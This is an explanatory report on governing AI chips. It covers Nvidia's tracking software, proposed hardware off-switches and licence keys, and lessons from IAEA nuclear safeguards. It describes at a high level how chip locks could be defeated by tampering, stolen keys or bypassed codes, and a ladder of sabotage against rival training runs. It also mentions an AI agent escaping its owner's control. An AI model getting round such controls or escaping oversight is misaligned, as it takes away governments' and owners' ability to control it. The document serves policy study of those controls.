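Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the Act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced processors and require each processor to verify its licence before connecting. His bill would be much closer to the CNAS proposal.

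### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program on their servers, which sends information about each chip's condition and location to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says the program is read-only and cannot change a customer's settings. The service can also check daily that a chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It monitors the older H100 and H200 without this check.

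Nvidia first offered the tool to customers as an option in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips. That is probably no more than one or two percent of the world's total, based on Epoch AI's estimate for late 2025.

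The new requirement should help with known cloud companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, but it will do much less to stop smugglers, who can leave the program off. Nvidia also sells many chips to computer makers, which sell finished machines to other companies. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling such machines, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

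Nvidia's decision to require some customers to use its own tracking software weakens one argument against the Chip Security Act. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed the conversation.

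### Chips already sold and chips from other makers

An off switch built into new chips would not affect the millions of AI chips already in use. A firmware update might add a licence requirement to some of them, but their owners would have to install it, and the owner of an air-gapped system could refuse.

Old chips wear out, and they become a poor choice for frontier training as faster ones appear. A switch built into new chips would therefore affect the largest training runs first and small copies of finished models last, because old servers can often still run those copies.

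Buyers might also turn to chips without a switch. Nvidia and AMD argue that tighter controls could speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). Both companies want to sell more chips, but their concern is reasonable. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia's executives over suspected tracking features in its H20 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Ansari also cites a mathematical model of export controls in which very strict rules speed up a rival's development and very loose ones allow steady evasion.

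Supporters of tracking reply that it could allow more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that without location checks officials must either restrict sales broadly or accept more smuggling. This argument is fairly convincing for tracking, because an honest buyer in Malaysia loses little by proving where its chips are, but less so for an off switch, because the buyer would need a foreign government's permission every few days or weeks to keep using them.

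For now, TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, so buyers have few alternatives. Ansari warns that this may change before the hardware is ready. A switch that came into wide use in the early 2030s would have limited value if buyers could get comparable chips from a country that had not adopted it.

### Tampering and stolen keys

The owner of a chip can spend months in a private laboratory trying to unlock it. To counter this, Petrie proposes putting thousands of small *security blocks* in each chip. Each block checks its own permits and controls some essential operation, such as adding numbers or directing data. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the circuits around them.

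The blocks would take up little of the chip. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Even if each block needed twice as many, the total would be only 1% of the chip's transistors, so design and testing would probably cost more than the added transistors.

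If an attacker had to alter 5,000 blocks and could alter one an hour, each chip would take seven months of continuous work. A government laboratory might unlock a few chips this way, but hardly the 145,000 in the training example. Petrie's stated goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. Eight unlocked chips could still run a finished model, so the design protects much better against secret training than against secret use of a trained model.

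Adding a hidden flaw before manufacture would be an easier attack, because every chip from the factory would then contain it. Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips to check that they match the design.

Anyone who stole the authority's private key could sign permits for any chip with the matching public key. In Petrie's main design, the public key is built into the chip's circuitry, so nobody could replace it after a theft. Petrie would reduce the risk by using different keys for different batches of chips and storing the private keys in secure hardware.

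If someone destroyed the private key and every backup, the chips would stop when their allowances ran out. The renewal service would also have to be very reliable. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day, would need two billion permits daily, or about 23,000 a second. Petrie recommends permits that last for days, so that a short network failure would not stop the chips.

Nvidia argues that such controls should not exist. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company points out that its chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars, and it has called built-in controls a gift to hackers. An attacker who shut down the licensing service could indeed eventually stop every chip that relied on it. But most of Nvidia's examples do not need the large clusters that train frontier models. A law could exempt medical and transport equipment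 and apply only to data-centre AI chips, though hospitals also use services that run in those data centres.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a similar objection to location checks. These checks carry less risk than an off switch, because an attacker who compromised a system that only reports location might learn where chips were or fake the results, but could not use it to turn the chips off.

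### Who should hold the key

The government that controlled the licensing authority would have great power over everyone else's computers. If the US government controlled the licences for a British hospital's chips, running an open-weight model would no longer protect the hospital from an order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline. A government could also use this power to punish a critic or favour one company over its rivals.

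The authority would also have trouble using the power precisely, because a permit allows a chip to run without recording what it is running. To stop a harmful model on unknown machines, officials might have to refuse renewal to every owner who could not account for their chips. A register of who owns which chips would narrow the search, but stolen chips would still be listed under the owners they were stolen from.

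Several researchers have therefore proposed that no single government should be able to sign a permit. In one version, described by Ansari, all or most of a chosen group of governments would have to approve. (Some nuclear weapons have coded locks for a similar reason, to prevent use without authorisation.) The number of signatures required affects both theft and abuse. With five governments, the possibilities include:

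| Signatures needed for a permit | Governments that must refuse to stop a chip | Keys a thief needs to forge a permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring all five signatures protects best against theft but lets any one government stop everyone's chips. Requiring three is a better compromise, because no government could act alone and a thief would need three keys. It would still do little to reassure a country outside the group, or one whose rivals held three of the five keys.

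Ansari rates shared approval of training runs as speculative, and no prototype exists. Governments would have to agree on who belonged to the group and what to do when a member did not respond. If they treated silence as refusal, a computer failure in one country could contribute to a shutdown in another. Longer permits would leave more time to reach a member that had not responded, but they would also let a dangerous system run for longer after the governments had decided to stop it.

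## How the levers compare with nuclear controls

If several governments shared control of AI chips, each would want proof that the others were complying. Governments have collected such proof about uranium and plutonium for more than half a century, and many proposals for AI agreements borrow their methods.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and nearly all the others promised never to make any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation linked to the United Nations, checks that the countries that made this promise keep it.

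### How nuclear controls work

The hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is getting the explosive material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form bomb-makers need, compared with about 90% in weapons-grade uranium. Raising that share, called *enrichment*, usually takes thousands of centrifuges. The other option, plutonium, forms inside reactor fuel and must then be separated from intensely radioactive waste.

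Countries that sell nuclear equipment control who can buy it. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Members generally sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material, and are especially cautious about selling enrichment equipment.

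The inspections, measurements and accounts that the IAEA uses are called *safeguards*. They work roughly like this:

1. **Declaration.** A government reports its nuclear facilities and how much material each one holds.
2. **Design checks.** Inspectors compare the building with its plans, during and after construction, to look for hidden rooms or pipes.
3. **Measurement.** They count and weigh containers, use radiation detectors, and send samples to laboratories.
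4. **Seals and cameras.** A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records who came near it. If neither shows a disturbance, inspectors can rely on their last count.
5. **Environmental sampling.** Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth. Enrichment scatters tiny particles, which can reveal work that nobody declared.
6. **Follow-up.** If the figures do not match, the IAEA asks for an explanation or more access. It can report a country to the UN Security Council, but cannot punish it.

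IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Baker puts the IAEA's 2022 verification budget at about $150 million, far less than the cost of one large AI data centre.

### How much material matters, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one bomb. It also estimates how quickly a country could turn each material into weapon parts. The figures below come from the IAEA's safeguards glossary, except the detection goals, which come from an earlier edition.

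| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
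| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA may accept longer detection times in countries where it has concluded there is no undeclared material. Some critics think the goals are already too lenient. Baker cites arguments that a bomb could need as little as an eighth of a significant quantity, and that modern centrifuges work faster than the planners assumed.

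In June 2025, for example, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). If all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

Nuclear inspectors can check a sample of containers instead of measuring everything. Suppose a country has removed material from 100 of its 1,000 containers. Each container that an inspector picks at random has a 90% chance of being intact, so the chance that 22 are all intact is about 0.9^22, or 10%. Checking 22 containers therefore gives about a 90% chance of catching the theft, which is the IAEA's standard for a "high" probability of detection.

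### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and confirmed that the declared material was there. Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that it had not opened to the inspectors. They discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the war.

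Inspectors had done what governments had asked. Under the standard agreement of the time, the IAEA checked declared material and had very limited means of looking for secret sites. According to experts cited by Baker, this gap existed because negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret facilities and thought that most countries could not build the necessary plants alone.

Governments then strengthened the system. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added controls on equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses, some of which Iraq had bought abroad. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme, which led in 1997 to the *Additional Protocol*. Countries that accept it must declare more of their activities, including uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors can visit declared locations at 24 hours' notice and, with some restrictions, take samples elsewhere.

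The record at declared sites is encouraging, according to Baker's review. No country is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, and none has acquired a nuclear weapon while a non-nuclear member of the NPT. But Iran, Libya and Syria built secret facilities that the older inspections missed. Good accounting at known sites seems to have pushed cheating to places inspectors did not visit.

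The Additional Protocol has a better record but has rarely been tested. Baker found only one country, Iran, that pursued a weapons programme while the protocol applied, and inspectors detected undeclared activities there. The IAEA depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspicious places. It often could not rule out secret work even in countries that had accepted the protocol, and in 2021 it was still evaluating 60 of the 132.

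False declarations can be useful evidence. Syria said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

An AI agreement that covered only registered data centres would have the same weakness as the inspections in Iraq. Inspectors could account for every registered chip while a government trained a model on chips it had never declared.

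### Countries that shut inspectors out

In North Korea, inspectors did find a discrepancy, but other governments did not stop the nuclear weapons programme. The first inspections, in 1992, revealed that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. After years of negotiations, it announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, more than a decade after the inspectors' warning.

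Iran has stayed in the treaty but has blocked most inspections since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily, but the IAEA withdrew them for safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In November 2026 inspectors still could not locate or verify Iran's highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

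The Los Angeles Times article *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that the IAEA used satellite images to observe regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel entrance in Isfahan, where Iran had stored enriched material. Without access, the IAEA could not determine what the vehicles were doing. Satellite images of an AI data centre can likewise show activity at the site but not its purpose.

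Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. At a council meeting in October, Russia and China voted against even adopting the agenda. An AI agreement that relied on the council would have an even more obvious problem, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can both veto its decisions.

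A gap in inspections would also do more lasting harm to an AI agreement than to a nuclear one. If Iran reopened its sites, inspectors could in principle find and weigh the uranium again. If a data centre shut inspectors out for a month, they could recount the chips when they returned, but could not know how many copies of a model had left the building.

### Chips are not uranium

Seven differences matter most when applying nuclear methods to AI.

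| | Nuclear weapons material | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Physical signature | Radiation, and particles that can linger for years | Power use and heat, mainly at large sites and only while they run |
| Copying | Impossible | Minutes over a fast connection |
| Owners | Governments and a limited number of licensed companies | Many companies, and anyone with an open-weight model and suitable hardware |
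| Civilian use | A measurable level of enrichment helps to separate fuel from bomb material | The same model can do harmless and harmful work |
| Speed of change | The material needed for a bomb changes little | The hardware needed for a given ability falls every year |
| Meaning of "off" | The material remains dangerous | The machine is harmless, but a copy may start elsewhere |

Chips are the closest match to uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the two have similar strategic importance, and that governments should track chips to keep them from terrorists and hostile states. Chip supply is even more concentrated, since many countries mine uranium but TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips.

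A significant quantity of chips is much harder to choose. Training the example frontier model took 145,000 chips, Covenant-72B needed about 160 at a time, and eight can run a finished model. If a treaty set its limit near 145,000, inspectors could focus on a few very large sites. A limit of eight would cover an enormous number of ordinary businesses. Either limit would also become outdated, as any computing threshold does.

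Chips also leave much less evidence than nuclear material. Ansari notes that they are not radioactive, so a border guard cannot find them with a radiation detector. He compares monitoring a data centre's power use to environmental sampling, but a cloth wiped across a centrifuge hall can reveal enrichment that ended years earlier, while a power reading shows only what a site is using at that moment. To investigate a finished training run, inspectors need old meter readings and logs, which the owner may have deleted or altered.

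The line between civilian and military use is also less clear for AI than for nuclear technology. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that an AI system that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a poison. It perhaps overstates how sharp the nuclear line is, because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. But an inspector can measure whether uranium is 4% or 90% enriched, and no instrument can take a comparable measurement of an AI model.

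Switching off is the one point on which AI looks easier to control than nuclear technology. A server stops working when it loses power, but a reactor goes on producing heat after operators stop the chain reaction, at first about 6% or 7% of its full power. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down after the tsunami knocked out their cooling. Used fuel also stays radioactive for many thousands of years and contains plutonium that someone could separate. Inspection is harder for AI, because a model's weights can be copied and sent to another country electronically. An inspector who finds a server switched off still has to find out where else the weights are, while one who finds nuclear fuel in place knows that the danger is still there.

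### The coded locks on nuclear weapons

Governments have also built switches into the weapons themselves. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe, some of which allied aircraft and missiles would have carried. These locks, called *permissive action links*, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that its guards do not normally have. Later versions also lock the user out after too many wrong attempts.

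Such a weapon would stay locked if it were stolen, even if nobody knew where it was. Chip licences that expire would work on the same principle, and they too would have to be in place before an emergency.

A weapon's operators may still resist a lock because it could fail when they need the weapon. The US Navy kept coded locks off its submarine missiles for decades, fearing that a crew cut off from Washington would be unable to fire. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the code for unlocking America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies this, but operators could plausibly defeat a lock this way, so inspectors of AI off switches should check that staff have not bypassed them.

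Klyman and Piliero report that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology that stops officers from launching a nuclear weapon without permission. Each side was safer if the other had this control. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has called for an equivalent for AI that rivals would each want to use.

Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, are a much better precedent for AI switches that each government controls itself than for switches under foreign control. Washington did not hold the codes to Soviet weapons. If each government held the keys to its own chips, it could guard against theft and rogue staff without giving a rival any power over it. Letting a foreign government hold the keys would be a far greater concession, and permissive action links are no evidence that governments would accept it. Model weights also differ from warheads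 because a thief could copy them and run them on chips that have no lock.

### Is nuclear verification a good model?

Baker gives a qualified yes. He considers only training on very large numbers of specialised chips. For most of the likely objections, he finds that governments have already accepted something as difficult or intrusive under nuclear controls.

A government might not want to disclose where its data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based and let inspectors visit. They protected some secrets by escorting the inspectors and covering parts of the missiles.

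**Disruption.** A company might not want foreigners inside its buildings. From 1988, up to 30 American monitors lived beside a Soviet missile factory, and up to 30 Soviet monitors lived beside an American one. They checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but did not enter the factories.

Governments might refuse to accept a complete inspection system at once. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The first limits on American and Soviet missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and other remote monitoring, and on-site inspections came with a treaty in 1987.

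Baker's conclusion depends on preparations that nobody has finished. Engineers would need an affordable way to check what chips have done without exposing a company's secrets, and governments would need to start a limited inspection system that they could expand later. Baker also assumes that ordinary chips could not be used to get around the rules, an assumption that becomes less certain as training over the internet improves.

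*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is more cautious about timing. It treats data-centre inspections as a long-term goal, limited to the largest clusters, and notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to settle on a standard inspection agreement. An AI agency that took as long would begin inspections around 2040.

Klyman and Piliero think the differences outweigh the similarities. They report that companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 while governments produced two, and that many strong models are free to download. They would therefore regulate behaviour more than possession. Their examples include a 1972 agreement on how American and Soviet ships should behave near each other, and a 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal companies' secrets through hacking.

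Agreements about behaviour can survive rapid changes in technology, but they are hard to enforce when nobody can tell who broke them. By 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the 2015 promise. Such agreements also restrain only those who make them, so they would not stop a criminal or an agent that had escaped its owner's control.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear experts from rival countries can measure the same object and agree on the result, but AI researchers have no way to examine a model and prove to other experts that it is safe. Inspectors could therefore verify a rule such as "no training run above 10^27 FLOP" much more easily than "no dangerous models".

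The two camps are closer than they first appear. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control who has enough chips to train the most advanced models, and Baker does not claim that inspectors could recover a model after its release. The nuclear analogy is useful for the period before and during a large training run, but misleading about what happens once the weights have spread.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

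Hendrycks and colleagues borrow a different idea from the nuclear age. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war partly because each could destroy the other even after being attacked, a situation known as mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an AI version, *mutual assured AI malfunction*, in which a country that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They describe a ladder of responses:

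1. Spy on the project.
2. Secretly damage it, for example by spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack its data centres or power plants with cyberattacks.
4. Attack those sites physically.
5. Threaten other targets or widen the conflict.

They argue that this threat already exists because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Burying one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building it normally, and spies could still get in. To keep the threat from causing a war, they suggest that governments make the escalation ladder clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

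The proposal does account for the possibility that a powerful country may ignore a treaty, but critics, including researchers at RAND, doubt that it would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a rival would have to guess how close an AI project was to becoming dangerous. If the rival waited too long, its threat would be useless, and if it acted too soon, it could start a war over a project that would have failed anyway.

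Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent, because a government that does not know it has been attacked has no reason to change its behaviour. Faults are routine in large training runs, but in a crisis a government might mistake a series of them for an attack. Even a successful strike might only delay a project if its owner kept the weights elsewhere, as Stuxnet only delayed Iran's enrichment.

The attacks on Iran are the best recent evidence about using force against a dangerous technology. They damaged its facilities, but they also ended most inspections, and the uranium is still unaccounted for. Iran now argues that it has no duty to accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. The case is only a partial test, because Iran could not threaten equivalent damage in return, as China and the United States could. It still raises a serious difficulty for Hendrycks and colleagues, who want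 rivals to threaten each other's data centres and also open their own to inspectors, because a government might reasonably fear that the inspectors were helping to choose targets.

### What inspectors could do at a large data centre

Several 2025 proposals adapt nuclear methods to AI in detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes design checks for hidden rooms, cameras that watch the chips, and inspections of suspected secret sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data centre's entrances as highly feasible within two years, since most large sites already have fences and cameras.

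| Nuclear method | At a declared data centre with 145,000 chips | For small, copied or hidden systems |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier export rules | Useful, because the buyer needs so many new chips | Weak, because a few old or resold chips are enough |
| Declared stocks | Useful, because inspectors can compare chips with sales and power records | Fails if the owner declares nothing; nobody can keep a full count of copied files |
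| Seals and cameras | Useful for detecting removed or altered chips | No use at a site that inspectors do not know about |
| Environmental sampling | No close equivalent; power and heat show only current activity | Fails |
| Routine inspection | Useful, especially during a long training run | Too many places to visit |
| Inspection of suspected sites | Useful for checking undeclared rooms or neighbouring buildings | Useful only after a tip, and may come too late to prevent copying |

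Random sampling would work well for counting chips. If an operator had secretly removed 1% of its 145,000 chips, or 1,450, inspectors would need to check only about 230 places at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one gap. If only eight chips were missing, they would have to check about 36,000 places for the same chance. Sampling can therefore detect the removal of enough chips to train a substantial model, but not the removal of one server.

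Monthly inspections would also be frequent enough to interrupt the example training run. If the run began the day after one inspection, it would be less than a third complete by the next. But someone could copy the smaller DeepSeek-V4 in a little over two minutes, so inspectors trying to prevent theft would need to monitor the network continuously.

Ansari recommends that chip hardware meet the standard the IAEA applies to its seals. A country may be able to break a seal, but it should not be able to hide the break. If inspectors found broken seals on hundreds of chips, other governments would have a reason to act even if nobody could prove what the chips had been doing.

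*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would go further by requiring owners to switch off their chips if inspectors could not establish that the chips were complying. Inspectors or approved equipment would continually check that the chips stayed off. The IAEA's more than 1,400 surveillance cameras are a precedent for this kind of monitoring.

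The draft would let chips keep serving existing models, but could limit the connections between them to prevent training. New training methods make such limits less effective, but the limits could still work. Covenant-72B's participants each moved more than two terabytes a day, even after compressing their updates. An eight-chip server that sends 250,000 thousand-word answers a day needs only about 1.5 gigabytes for the text, so a daily limit on data could still block this kind of training while allowing the server to run. It would work less well for services that send video, or for reinforcement learning, in which much of the work looks like ordinary serving.

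None of these methods would find eight chips in an office. A government that suspected a hidden system would depend mostly on people who knew about it, as the IAEA often does. The US State Department is offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and an AI agreement could reward and protect employees who reported secret training. An informant might lead inspectors to the right building, but they would still need permission to enter, and they could not reach any copy of the system already moved elsewhere.
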